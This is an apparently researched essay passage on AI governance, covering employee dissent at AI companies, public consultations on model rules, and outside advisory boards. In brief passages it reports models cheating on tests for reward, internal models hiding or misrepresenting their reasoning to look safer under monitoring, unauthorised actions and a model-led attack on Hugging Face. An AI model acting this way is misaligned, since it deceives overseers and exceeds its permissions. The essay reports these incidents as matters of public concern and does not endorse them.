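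The added wording matched part of what the employees wanted, but it is unclear how much the letter contributed, because customers and outside lawyers had also criticised the agreement. Caitlin Kalinowski, who led OpenAI's robotics hardware work, still resigned in March, saying that surveillance without judicial oversight and lethal autonomy without human authorisation had deserved more deliberation. OpenAI replied that the agreement ruled out domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. Google does not appear to have publicly adopted the limits in response to the letter.

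### A petition that executives signed

In July 2026, staff across the industry petitioned the US government instead of their employers. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement with 1,171 signatories when first published, asks the government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately slowing automated AI development. It says that each company is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. The signatories include Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division.

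*More than 1,200 AI workers are asking for Washington's help* (Nolan, 2026) points out that the statement doesn't ask any company to slow down now. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, said they wanted the option to pause later rather than a pause now. This made the statement safe to sign, and employees whose chief executives also signed it were hardly dissenting.

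The statement may still have made later dissent easier. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines and a co-founder of OpenAI, wrote that he had signed because it "helps establish common knowledge" about the possible need for coordination. In Granovetter's terms, an employee who privately worried about the pace of development could now see that more than a thousand colleagues had said something similar.

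### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who worked on the initial training of AI models, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026. In seven posts on X, he accused Anthropic and his previous employer, OpenAI, of "gambling with our lives" by racing to build self-improving superintelligence. He thought the companies' safety work was inadequate under competitive pressure, though Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, stresses that Coxon didn't call it fake. Coxon also thought private companies shouldn't be deciding alone whether to develop superintelligence, and suggested that the solution might require "a temporary ban on improving model capabilities".

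Coxon's posts had 169 million views within five days, according to *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026), a blog post about his resignation. Jan Leike's complaint in 2024 that safety at OpenAI had "taken a backseat to shiny products" had reached about 6 million. Paddo attributes the difference to the public agreement of Coxon's colleagues. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote that Coxon was correct and put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10%. He also wrote that Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, another senior Anthropic researcher, wrote in a personal capacity that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are", according to *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026).

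Their support matters more than Coxon's experience of Anthropic, which he had joined only that summer. But the 10% figure is still Hubinger's personal estimate, and the researchers who agreed with Coxon were a small, self-selected group.

Anthropic officially responded that it had some of the strongest safeguards in the industry. According to paddo, Amodei went further and told CNN on 13 September that he mostly agreed with Coxon. In his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), published a day earlier, he committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access. Altman wrote that OpenAI would do the same, as quoted in *Pacing the frontier* (Reece, 2026).

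This was a real change of policy, but not the one Coxon had suggested. Amodei wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". There is also little evidence that the resignation caused the change. Amodei gave two reasons, AI's growing role in building its successors and the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's models. He had signed a statement on the same theme in July, and a three-step plan with an international component probably took longer than four days to prepare. Coxon may have affected the timing or the tone. The essay doesn't credit the resignation, but that doesn't settle the matter, because a chief executive has reasons not to say that a resignation changed his mind.

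Nolan also writes that both companies had paused some training partly in response to staff concern. They paused it to investigate incidents in which models had taken unauthorised actions, which would have been a good reason to pause even if no employee had complained.

Senator Bernie Sanders agreed with Coxon and said he would soon introduce a bill to pause AI development, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). Paddo notes that Sanders was already drafting the bill.

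Coxon's warning was general enough for Amodei to agree with most of it and continue training models. An executive who publicly agreed with the tester's finding that a model helps with one in five attacks on hospitals would have to explain why he was still releasing it. But the tester can't publish that figure without risking a lawsuit, whereas Coxon could give his opinion of the whole industry without disclosing a test result.

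### David Robinson's departure from OpenAI

On 3 October 2026, two days after news broke that OpenAI had dismissed three safety employees, David Robinson explained in The Atlantic why he had left the company. According to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026), he had spent three and a half years there, led transparency work on the safety team and written the safety reports for 12 launches.

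He argued that the company had succeeded by trial and error, and that this was too dangerous with more capable models. He praised his former colleagues but wrote that OpenAI "sprints from one launch to the next" without enough care. He wanted AI companies to learn from nuclear power plants, where layers of backup and slow planning stop one person's mistake from causing a disaster.

OpenAI replied that it was tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers and improving live monitoring of its models (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*). These measures could add the kind of backup Robinson wants, but they don't address his complaint about speed.

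OpenAI made two cautious decisions around this time. It shelved the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra that same week because the model had failed the company's own safety tests. It had also paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access. Both decisions can be explained without Robinson's resignation, and the pause had ended before his essay appeared. If anything, the shelved launch is evidence that OpenAI's internal tests can sometimes stop a release, which makes his criticism of its culture somewhat less convincing. He might answer that a company with enough time to prepare would have found the problem earlier.

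Robinson's demand is also difficult to check. There is no agreed way to tell whether OpenAI has become as careful as a nuclear plant operator, whereas anyone can see whether Google renewed a contract.

### Anonymous dissent in November 2026

Employees can also put pressure on executives without signing anything. Axios had more than two dozen sources for its 24 November report on unreleased models at Anthropic and OpenAI. According to Mills, they did not all want the same thing. Some thought the companies could solve the control problems, while others wanted them to stop training new models entirely. There was also debate about keeping the most capable models for internal use.

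The sources gave technical reasons for their concern. Companies train models partly by rewarding them for passing tests, and more capable models are better at earning the reward by cheating. Researchers have monitored models by reading their written reasoning, but some of the most advanced internal models hide that reasoning or produce a misleading version, which could make them look safer in tests than they are.

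Anonymity protected the sources but made their numbers hard to interpret. Some were outside the two companies, and readers can't tell how many worked on safety or held senior positions. An open letter with 25 names would have expressed fewer views but given executives a clearer idea of who might leave.

An Anthropic spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", which is a good objection to one of the proposals. Models that the companies had not released carried out the Hugging Face attack.

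Six days later, Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) treated the delay as news, but the spokesperson had apparently already referred to it in the Axios report. The report therefore can't have caused the delay, although the timing of the announcement made it look that way. The internal arguments that Axios described could have contributed, though Amodei said only that no incident had prompted the decision.

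He also announced that Anthropic would pause the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. That is closer to what some of the sources wanted, although the stated reason was misuse by people, and the sources were mainly worried about controlling the model itself.

### What a company loses when careful people leave

A public resignation can inform outsiders but make the company less cautious, because exit weakens voice, as Hirschman argued. Suppose eight members of a 20-person safety team would object to a rushed launch. If four of them resign and the company replaces them with people comfortable with its pace, only four potential objectors remain.

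OpenAI lost many safety staff in 2024. Leike and Ilya Sutskever, who led its superalignment team, left in May, and the company then disbanded the team. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had left earlier that year, told Fortune (2024) that only about 16 of roughly 30 people working on the safety of artificial general intelligence remained. He also described a "chilling effect" on people trying to publish research about the technology's risks. After OpenAI reassigned Aleksander Mądry, a former senior employee complained that he had at one point been the only person in a safety role with real power, according to Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*.

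These accounts come from people who had left OpenAI or were critical of it, and the company has since hired other safety staff. People also give up less by resigning if they had little influence. Leike said he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's priorities for some time. Miles Brundage, another senior safety employee who left in 2024, said that limits on what he could publish were one of his reasons.

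Some people who resign continue their work elsewhere. Leike moved to Anthropic and signed the July 2026 statement as an employee there, so his resignation may have moved safety expertise between companies without reducing the total. Coxon left the industry.

An employee can usually put pressure on a company by resigning only once, and the resignation has no effect if executives have already accepted the consequences. In February 2026 a researcher left OpenAI over what she called "deep reservations" about its advertising strategy, according to CNN (2026). OpenAI went ahead with the advertising. If the tester resigned over the hospital requests, she would have no further say over the launch and would lose access to later results, including any that showed the company had fixed the problem.

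### When most of the staff want something else

The most powerful staff campaign at an AI company supported its chief executive. On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board removed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Within days, 738 of the company's 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, which had said it would hire them, unless the directors reinstated Altman and resigned.

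The employees' threat to leave in their letter was credible because nearly all of them could work elsewhere, and OpenAI would have been worth very little without them. Altman returned after five days, and most of the directors left the board. Fortune (2025) attributes his return to pressure from both employees and investors. The investors also had reason to fear that the staff would leave, so the letter was very probably one of the main causes.

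Employees had a financial interest in the outcome. OpenAI was arranging a sale of employee shares that valued the company at about $86 billion, and many of them would have lost a lot of money if the sale had collapsed. But money may not have been their main motive. Many admired Altman or wanted to save their work, and the board had given them almost no explanation. Even Sutskever, who had voted for the removal as a director, signed the letter. A law firm's review later found that the directors had acted because of a breakdown in trust, not because of concerns about product safety.

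But it did remove most of the people with formal authority to dismiss the chief executive, whatever the signatories intended. The features that helped the Maven protesters helped the signatories even more, because almost everyone signed. A petition that large can put pressure on people who disagree. Leopold Aschenbrenner, one of only 32 employees who had not signed, later said he had felt pressure to sign.

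The tester could face the same problem on a smaller scale. If she organised a petition to delay the launch, colleagues who expected a successful release to raise the value of their shares could organise a counter-petition. Theirs might well get more signatures, even though only five people in the company have seen the failure rate.

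## How companies consult the public about AI behaviour

People outside an AI company, such as hospital staff and patients, can have a stake in a product launch but can't sign a staff petition. Since 2023, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta have asked well over 100,000 people for their views on AI, but only a few thousand of them discussed how a model should behave. The rest answered broader questions about their hopes and fears.

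The two most relevant documents are Claude's constitution, which Anthropic uses to train its models, and the Model Spec, OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave.

### Three ways of asking

In a survey, the company writes the questions and a polling firm finds people who resemble the population, each of whom answers alone. This is the easiest way to reach a lot of people, but many of them will be giving an opinion on something they have never thought about, and they can't raise subjects the company left out.

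Online voting on statements gives participants more control over the agenda. On Polis, the best-known platform, people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements and can add their own for others to vote on. The software groups people who vote alike. Participants don't have to talk to one another, so the result still mostly reflects first impressions.

Deliberative polling, which the political scientist James Fishkin developed in the late 1980s, tries to find out what people would think if they had time and information. The organisers:

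1. recruit a representative sample and give everyone a questionnaire
2. send them briefing material with arguments for and against each proposal
3. put them into small groups to discuss the proposals and agree on questions for a panel of experts
4. give everyone the same questionnaire again

The main result is the change between the two questionnaires. A control group that answers both without deliberating helps show whether the discussion or something in the news caused the change. One drawback is that the participants no longer resemble a public that hasn't had the briefing. Another is that whoever writes the briefing can influence the participants' final views.

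### Collective Constitutional AI, from recruitment to a trained model

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked about a thousand Americans to propose rules for a chatbot and then trained a model on the result. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes it as probably the first language model trained on principles written by members of the public.

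A survey company recruited 1,002 US adults who matched the population on age, gender, income and region, but it couldn't balance the sample by race. The researchers screened out people who had never read about generative AI or discussed it with anyone, because a pilot without this filter had produced poor data.

The researchers started the vote on Polis with 21 statements of their own, seven of which they had adapted from Anthropic's existing constitution. Participants had to vote on 30 statements before they could add one. They submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.

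The researchers cut the statements to 275 by removing duplicates, nonsense, hateful statements and some they considered irrelevant. They rejected "The AI should report illegal activity" as irrelevant because a constitution can't give a model the means to report anything. That is a reasonable technical point, but rejecting the statement also meant that the finished constitution couldn't take a position on such reporting.

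The software then sorted the participants into two groups by how they had voted. One had 708 members and the other 386, which adds up to more than the stated number of participants. For each statement, the researchers multiplied the estimated share of one group that agreed by the share of the other:

score = (share of group A that agrees) × (share of group B that agrees)

Huang and colleagues call this "group-aware consensus". A score of 1 means everyone in both groups agrees, and a score of 0 means nobody in at least one group does. The scores ran from 0.04 to 0.96, with a median of 0.70.

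The researchers took the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, which put the cut-off at 0.723 and excluded more than half of the statements. They chose 95 because Anthropic's own constitution contained 95 ideas, and they wanted the two documents to be similar enough for the training to work. A statement scoring 0.71 was therefore left out because of a target that the participants had no part in setting.

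Next, the researchers merged similar statements and turned them into instructions. "AI should be respectful", for example, became "Choose the response that is most respectful". In Constitutional AI, Anthropic's training method, a model produces pairs of answers, and an AI judges which answer in each pair fits a principle better. Training then makes the model more likely to give the preferred kind of answer. The researchers trained one model on the public's constitution and another on Anthropic's, and kept everything else the same.

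### What the public's constitution changed

The two constitutions shared about half their ideas. The public's version emphasized objectivity and access for people with disabilities more, and it more often described what the model should do than what it should avoid.

Huang and colleagues found almost no difference in ability between the public's model and Anthropic's. The public's model scored 72.3% on a test of general knowledge and 85.6% on school mathematics, against 72.4% and 85.2% for Anthropic's. The public's model showed less bias in all nine categories of a test of whether a model relies on stereotypes when a question doesn't contain enough information to answer it. Human raters found the two about equally helpful. Anthropic's model scored 22 points higher on harmlessness, on a rating scale like the one used in chess, and the gap was only just statistically significant. On the usual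 chess scale, a 22-point lead means winning about 53% of comparisons.

The models did answer some questions differently. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public's model explained at length why scientists think it was real, while the other model declined to answer. The public's model declined more often on political opinion questions, probably because its constitution stressed impartiality. As a result, its answers resembled those of Americans of every political leaning slightly less than the other model's did.

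These comparisons don't measure how closely the model followed the public's rules. *C3AI* (2025), a later study of such constitutions, noted that nobody had yet investigated whether a model trained this way follows each of its principles. Huang and colleagues also left the model to resolve conflicts between principles.

The tester's problem falls into this gap. Almost everyone would vote for "The AI should not help people attack hospitals", and her company would agree, but she has found that the model helps with such attacks one time in five.

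### How majority voting and cross-group voting differ

A law paper, *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), objects that the process amounts to a kind of majority rule, in which the principles that most participants choose would govern. The selection didn't quite work that way. Suppose 100 people vote on two statements, and 20 of them, group B, mostly defend computer networks for a living and need to know how attacks work.

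| Statement | Group A (80 people) | Group B (20 people) | Everyone | Cross-group score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The AI should refuse every question about breaking into computers | 80 agree (100%) | 8 agree (40%) | 88% | 1.00 × 0.40 = 0.40 |
| The AI should explain why it refuses a request | 68 agree (85%) | 18 agree (90%) | 86% | 0.85 × 0.90 = 0.765 |

If there is room for only one statement, majority voting selects the first and the cross-group rule selects the second. With the 0.723 cut-off, the first statement would fail even if there were room for both. Agreement within a group cannot exceed 100%, so a statement can pass only if at least 72.3% of each group supports it. Either group, however small, can therefore block a statement.

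But the rule protects a minority only if its members vote alike on enough statements for the software to put them in their own group. Five wheelchair users among the 100 would probably be spread across both groups, and the majority in each could outvote them.

The cut-off also gets harder to meet as the number of groups grows. If 90% of every group agrees, the score is 0.81 with two groups but only 0.59 with five. A rule like this favours statements that hardly anyone would dispute. When a contested statement fails, the rest of the model's training, which the company controls, determines how the model handles the question.

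### OpenAI's grants for democratic experiments

OpenAI announced its "Democratic Inputs to AI" programme in May 2023. Nearly 1,000 teams applied, and OpenAI gave ten of them $100,000 each to test democratic ways of deciding what rules AI systems should follow, within the limits of the law. It suggested questions, such as when an AI assistant should give medical advice or emotional support, and the teams chose their own methods and participants. OpenAI said from the start that the results wouldn't be binding, at least for the time being.

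One team asked 500 Americans what an AI should take into account when it talks to someone about a divisive subject such as abortion. The team then asked them which of these values were wiser than others, and combined the answers into a map. Another team used language models to write statements to represent the views of different groups.

In January 2024 OpenAI reported that people's views could change from one day to the next. This is a problem for any company that wants to base lasting rules on a single vote. OpenAI also reported that teams had struggled to recruit participants with poor internet access, and said it would form a "collective alignment" team to continue the work.

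The programme cost $1 million in grants. That is very little for a frontier AI company, so cost is unlikely to be the main reason experiments like these are still rare.

### OpenAI's collective alignment study

In February 2025, OpenAI said it was running pilot studies with around 1,000 people because it wanted much broader public input into the Model Spec. That August, its *Collective alignment* (2025) reported the results of a study with about 1,000 participants in 19 countries. About a third lived in the United States, and all had to be able to read English.

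OpenAI chose the prompts, most of them on subjects where people disagree about what makes a good answer. Each participant reviewed five to 20 prompts, ranking four answers to each and explaining the ranking. Three of the answers reflected different opinions about how to respond, and the fourth came from OpenAI's GPT-4o model.

The participants didn't review the Model Spec itself. OpenAI had an AI model rank the same answers according to the Spec and compared its rankings with theirs. The two sets of rankings agreed about 80% of the time. The disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

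The 80% figure shows only that people and the AI ranker tended to prefer the same answers, which is different from approval of the Model Spec. OpenAI acknowledges that the ranker's earlier training on human preferences probably influenced how it interpreted the Spec, so some of the agreement may come from that training and not from the Spec's text. The average also hides differences between subjects. There is little need to consult people about whether a model should admit uncertainty, and the disagreements were mostly on the subjects where consultation is most useful.

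OpenAI used two methods to turn the disagreements into proposals. In the first, an AI model looked for patterns, drafted changes to the Spec and tested whether they brought the ranker's judgements closer to those of the participants. In the second, a researcher read the responses and drafted changes. The researcher noticed a preference that the AI missed, which was that participants would want the model to notice indirect signs of suicidal intent. However, a researcher could not read responses from a million people.

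OpenAI then reviewed the proposals internally, adopting some, deferring others and setting others aside "based on principle or feasibility". It was less likely to accept changes to rules higher in the Spec's hierarchy, so the public had the least influence over the most important rules. OpenAI didn't ask the participants whether the final proposals matched what they had meant.

Some of this caution is sensible. A participant who looks at one persuasive political message can't see the effect of generating a million of them, each tailored to a different voter. OpenAI also published the data and discussed the main areas where it hadn't done what participants preferred, so outsiders can check at least part of its reasoning.

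### Meta's community forums

Meta used deliberative polling in an October 2023 forum of 1,545 people from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States, according to the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Navigating the Future of AI*. The lab ran the forum with Meta and the Behavioural Insights Team, a consultancy. The guiding question was "What principles should guide generative AI's engagement with users?"

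By the end, majorities in each country thought that chatbots should be able to use past conversations to improve their answers, and that they could behave in human-like ways, as long as users knew about it. Participants also became more positive about AI. *Meta study says it hosted special event that shifted opinion on AI* reports that 49.8% of the 393 American participants thought AI had a positive impact before the forum, and more than 50% did afterwards. One person is about a quarter of a percentage point in a group of that size, so the shift could have been large, or only one or two people could have changed their minds.

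According to Meta, a second forum on generative AI, in October 2024, had 887 participants in India, Turkey, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia and South Africa. They discussed AI agents, which act on a user's behalf. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta and Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab Release Results from Second Community Forum* gives the two questions as how agents should provide "proactive, personalized experiences" and how agents and users should interact. The first question presupposes that agents should be proactive and personalised, although participants could presumably have objected to this in the discussion.

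Meta hasn't clearly explained how input from these forums would shape its products. After the 2023 event, it told Democracy Technologies that it was still working out how best to bring such input into its system but that "the commitment is very real". Writing for Meta, Broxmeyer (2024) said in *Leading the Way in Governance Innovation With Community Forums on AI* that the company was publishing the results so that other companies, researchers and governments could use them. The Behavioural Insights Team concluded that such forums produce concrete recommendations and are feasible, though feasibility was probably never the main doubt. The team designed the 2023 forum for Meta, so it isn't a neutral judge.

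### Anthropic's interviews and survey

In the largest exercise so far, Anthropic invited everyone with a Claude account to be interviewed by a version of Claude during one week of December 2025. *What 81,000 people want from AI*, which Anthropic published in March 2026, covers 80,508 interviews in 159 countries and 70 languages. Researchers set the main questions, and Claude asked follow-ups and later sorted the answers into categories.

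People most often wanted AI to take over routine work so that they could do their jobs better (19%). When the interviewer asked why, many said they wanted more time with their families. Their most common worry was that AI is unreliable (27%), followed by its effect on jobs and the economy (22%) and the loss of human autonomy (22%).

The participants were all Claude users who chose to take part, and the interview asked about their hopes before their fears. Anthropic acknowledges that both could make the results more positive. It says the findings inform how it builds Claude and what it studies next. The first follow-up it described was another study of whether Claude improves people's wellbeing over time.

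Anthropic also paid for a conventional survey. The polling firm YouGov questioned 51,993 Americans in November and December 2025, and Anthropic (2026) published the results in June. Among people who used AI at work every day, 54% worried about job losses, compared with 70% of those who didn't use AI at all. A survey of only Claude users would have left out this more worried group.

Anthropic asked the public some questions that were uncomfortable for an AI company. When respondents chose their top three ways to make sure AI benefits humanity from a list, 47% included holding companies legally liable for harm, 44% included putting safety before growth, and 27% included slowing development down. Seventy-one percent wanted the government involved in developing and regulating AI.

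### Public input to the 2026 rulebooks

Anthropic replaced Claude's constitution in January 2026, after the fieldwork for both studies but before their publication. It said it had asked outside experts and earlier Claude models for feedback, but mentioned no public vote or survey.

Abiri (2026), in *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, finds this frustrating because Anthropic's own experiment in 2023 had shown that public input was possible and led to different rules. He writes that the new constitution doesn't mention the experiment and uses none of its lessons. The first point is fair, but the second is harder to establish. Anthropic wants Claude to draw on a full range of political and religious viewpoints, which is close to the impartiality that the public asked for, though the company could have arrived at this without the experiment. It had also used one of the experiment's results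 in 2024, when it added a principle on respect for disability rights to the constitution for its Claude 3 models.

Anthropic has since consulted more widely, though not among the general public. Its *Widening the conversation on frontier AI* (2026) describes discussions with scholars, clergy and philosophers from more than 15 religious and cross-cultural groups, which the company hopes "might inform" the constitution. In one discussion, scholars of character formation described how a mentor can act as an external conscience. This led researchers to give Claude a tool that reminded it of its ethical commitments in the middle of a task. Claude misbehaved markedly less in several internal tests, though Anthropic doesn't yet know whether the reminder helped or just the pause. This is one of the few cases where outsiders can trace an idea from a consultation to a change in a model's behaviour,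 though only in an experiment.

At OpenAI, any employee can propose a change to the Model Spec, and a group of staff from across the company approves the final text. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) lists public feedback among the reasons for updates, along with internal problems, policy changes and new products. The company says it has made many changes because of such feedback.

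In October 2026, OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec around five values and asked people where they disagreed with how it balanced them (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*). Anyone can answer, which is an advantage over a study with selected prompts. But people were commenting on a finished text, and those who comment on a long technical document are unlikely to be representative of ChatGPT's users.

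### Whether consultation makes the rules legitimate

A company can consult the public to learn what people think or to gain legitimacy for its decisions. The consultations have been fairly useful for learning what people think. They showed that people care more about accessibility than Anthropic's staff had assumed, and that OpenAI's rules were furthest from public opinion on political and sexual content.

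The Freeman Spogli Institute's *Deliberative Democracy and the Ethical Challenges of Generative AI* argues that people affected by a policy should have the right to discuss its contents and understand the reasons for it. Huang and colleagues draw on the philosopher Iason Gabriel's idea that people may accept rules they disagree with if the procedure for choosing them was fair. Such a procedure would have to be fair in who sets the questions, who takes part and who decides.

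| Exercise | Who chose the questions | Who took part | How answers became rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collective Constitutional AI | Researchers set the topic and first statements; participants added more | 1,002 US adults who had heard of generative AI | Cross-group score, then rewording by researchers, for an experimental model |
| Democratic Inputs to AI | OpenAI suggested them; teams developed them | Different for each team | No set route |
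| Collective alignment | OpenAI | About 1,000 people in 19 countries | AI and staff drafted changes; internal review decided |
| Meta's forums | Meta and its partners | 1,545 people in four countries, then 887 in five | No set route |
| Anthropic's interviews | Anthropic, with follow-ups by Claude | 80,508 Claude users | No set route |
| Anthropic's survey | Anthropic | 51,993 Americans | No set route |
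| Religious and cross-cultural dialogues | Anthropic set the theme | Scholars, clergy and philosophers it invited | Ideas for experiments; may inform the constitution |
| Comments on the Model Spec | Anyone, in response to OpenAI's text | Anyone who chose to comment | Staff propose changes; internal approval |

None of the companies appears to have promised in advance to adopt the results, or even to reply to them.

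In most cases, companies asked the public narrow questions. Participants could say how a chatbot should talk about politics, but not whether a company should release a model two weeks after a worrying test. Anthropic came closest to asking about such decisions when it surveyed people about slowing development, but its question was general and did not concern any decision the company faced.

A large sample can also include too few people from some countries to represent them well. If a third of OpenAI's participants lived in the United States, the other 18 countries averaged about 37 participants each. With a random sample of 37 people, a result of 50% could easily be 34% or 66% in the country as a whole. The 2023 experiment had a more solid sample, but it included only Americans, while people in dozens of countries use Claude.

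The most serious objection to these consultations is that the company still makes the decisions. Abiri argues that publishing a rulebook makes a company transparent but not accountable to the people its model affects, and that only public institutions can provide democratic authority. The survey that Anthropic paid for gives him some support. Only 15% of Americans trusted AI companies to make decisions about AI, the lowest share for any institution in the survey. Independent experts were trusted most, at 43%. But only 20% trusted the federal government, so moving the decisions to a legislature might make them more legitimate without making them much more trusted.

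Companies also have a reasonable case against binding votes. Participants often judge one answer at a time, without seeing safety evidence or having to choose between conflicting principles. They could sincerely vote for a more permissive rule that would make the model dangerous. This is a reason for a company to keep a veto, but not to use it without explanation. Before a consultation, a company could commit to publishing every proposal that passes a set threshold, along with its decision and reasons, and to showing participants the final wording before it takes effect. OpenAI did part of this voluntarily in 2025. A fixed commitment would require the company to explain its decisions even when the public's answer was inconvenient.

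## Advisory boards, affected groups and the limits of consultation

Unlike a survey, which ends when the company has its results, a standing body of outsiders can return to a subject months later and object again if nothing has changed. If the tester's company had a panel of six people who run computer security at hospitals, several conditions would affect whether they had any influence over the launch.

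The panel would need a mandate that covers launches, because otherwise the company could tell a panel on medical uses of AI that safeguards against hacking are outside its remit. It would need access to information such as the one-in-five figure. It would also need the power to publish, because otherwise its members could object only to the people who had approved the launch. Someone other than the executives they may have to criticise should fund and appoint them. The company should also be required to answer them.

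These conditions depend on one another. A panel that has been given no information gains little from a right to publish, and a company can meet a duty to answer with a token reply if nobody else will read it.

### Google's external council

On 26 March 2019, Google appointed eight outsiders to an Advanced Technology External Advisory Council. In *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI*, Walker (2019) wrote that they would consider difficult questions, such as facial recognition, that arose under the company's AI principles. They would meet four times that year, and Google planned to publish a report on the discussions.

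One member was Kay Coles James, president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. In an open letter quoted by Fortune (2019), employees called her views "vocally anti-trans, anti-LGBTQ, and anti-immigrant". Nearly 2,500 employees and more than 300 outside experts and advocates signed a petition for her removal, according to Common Dreams (2019). Google closed the whole council on 4 April, apparently before it had met. Walker said it couldn't function as intended "in the current environment".

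The petitioners had asked Google to remove one member, James, because they thought someone with her views shouldn't advise on whether AI treats minorities fairly. Google could reasonably have replied that many users share her politics, and that a council made up of people its staff like would miss some objections. The dispute over membership drew attention away from how little the council could do. Google had not promised to respond to its advice or show it any particular product, and four meetings a year would probably have had little effect on a launch, whoever attended.

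### Axon's ethics board

Axon makes Taser stun guns and body cameras for police. Its AI Ethics Board, which began in 2018, saw plans for new products and published its own reports. The Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022) credits the board with Axon's decisions to keep facial recognition out of its products, withdraw a tool for collecting data from social media and support legislation on licence plate readers.

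In spring 2022 the board considered a small trial of drones armed with Tasers, for situations where an officer might otherwise fire a gun. It voted 8–4 against the trial and set out the controls it would want if Axon went ahead anyway. On 2 June, nine days after the school shooting in Uvalde, Texas, Axon announced a much bigger plan to station Taser drones in schools and other public places, surrounded by live-streaming cameras.

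Axon had committed to consulting its ethics board before doing something like announcing plans for a Taser-armed drone. In The Markup's *Axon's ethics board resigned over Taser-armed drones* (2023), the former chair, Barry Friedman, recalled begging the chief executive, Rick Smith, not to go public without consulting the board. Nine of the 12 members resigned on 6 June, including Miles Brundage, who was then at OpenAI. Fronteras Desk's *Axon halts plans for Taser drone as 9 on ethics board resign* reported Smith's defence that the drone could save lives and that the public should be able to discuss the idea. Axon paused the project, according to Government Fleet's *Axon Pauses Development of Active Shooter Response Drone* (2022).

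The public row over the announcement therefore had more effect than the 8–4 vote. But by resigning, the nine board members also gave up the chance to see Axon's products early. Axon bought a maker of military drones the following year. In December 2025, police in Edmonton, Canada, began testing Axon body cameras with facial recognition, which the board had persuaded the company to leave out. Axon described the test as early research. Nobody knows whether the old board would have prevented the test, but Axon would at least have had to explain it to people who remembered the earlier decision.

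### Meta's Oversight Board

Meta's Oversight Board reviews the company's decisions to remove or keep individual posts on Facebook, Instagram and Threads. Users can appeal to the board, and Meta can refer cases to it. The board's charter (Oversight Board, 2023) requires Meta to carry out the board's rulings unless doing so could break the law, and the bylaws (Oversight Board, 2025) set a deadline of seven days. Meta can reject the board's policy recommendations but must respond to them publicly within 60 days.

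Meta finances the Oversight Board through a trust and can't take back money it has paid in. Meta also chooses the trustees, who formally appoint the board's members, but the board selects its own new members and the trustees can't remove anyone because of a ruling. The board's access to information is less well protected. Meta must provide the post, its history and the reasons for Meta's decision, but it can refuse further requests if it determines that the board doesn't reasonably need the information.

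The Oversight Board's *2024 Annual Report* (2025) counted 317 recommendations since 2021. For 74% of them, Meta had implemented the recommendation, was working on it or said it already did what the board wanted. The last group required no change, so the share that changed Meta's practices must be lower. Still, some recommendations have had measurable effects. According to Turner's *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board* (2026), Meta followed the board's guidance on telling users when it removes a post because of a government report, and over a year its notification rates rose by 9% on Facebook and 16% on Instagram.

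Meta can also leave a recommendation unmet for years. After Brazil's election in October 2022, the board asked Meta to publish measures of how well it protects elections. The Oversight Board (2026) complained that Meta still hadn't published any. The board doesn't control large policy changes either. Paul and Wang (2025), in *Meta’s oversight board rebukes company over policy overhaul*, described the board's criticism of changes that Meta had already announced that January.

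Meta's Oversight Board can issue both binding orders and non-binding recommendations in a single case. In September 2026 it ordered Facebook to remove deepfakes (realistic fake media made with AI) of a Scottish councillor and a Muslim campaigner, and Meta had to obey. *Oversight Board says Meta's deepfake rules are fundamentally inadequate* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the board also considered Meta's deepfake rules inadequate and made nine recommendations about them, but Meta is free to reject them all.

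The Oversight Board's funding is less secure than the trust makes it look. Meta committed $130 million in 2019 and $150 million in 2022, and later promised at least $35 million a year through 2027. Carozza's *Meta Reaffirms Commitment To Oversight Board With Additional Funding* announced an extension through 2028. But Platformer's *Meta has discussed ending funding to the Oversight Board* cited unnamed sources who said that Meta had cut funding significantly this year and might stop after 2028. An irrevocable grant protects money the board already has, but Meta will decide on the next one. The board's members know this and have continued to criticise Meta in public.

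Meta's Oversight Board has no authority over whether the company releases an AI model. Even its expedited reviews can take 30 days, which would be too slow for a launch two weeks away.

### OpenAI's wellbeing council and "adult mode"

OpenAI introduced its eight-member Expert Council on Well-Being and AI on 14 October 2025. An earlier announcement, OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone*, said the council would advise on product, research and policy decisions. The mandate is broad, but OpenAI's *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025) mentions no public reports, independent budget or duty to reply, and says that the company remains responsible for its decisions.

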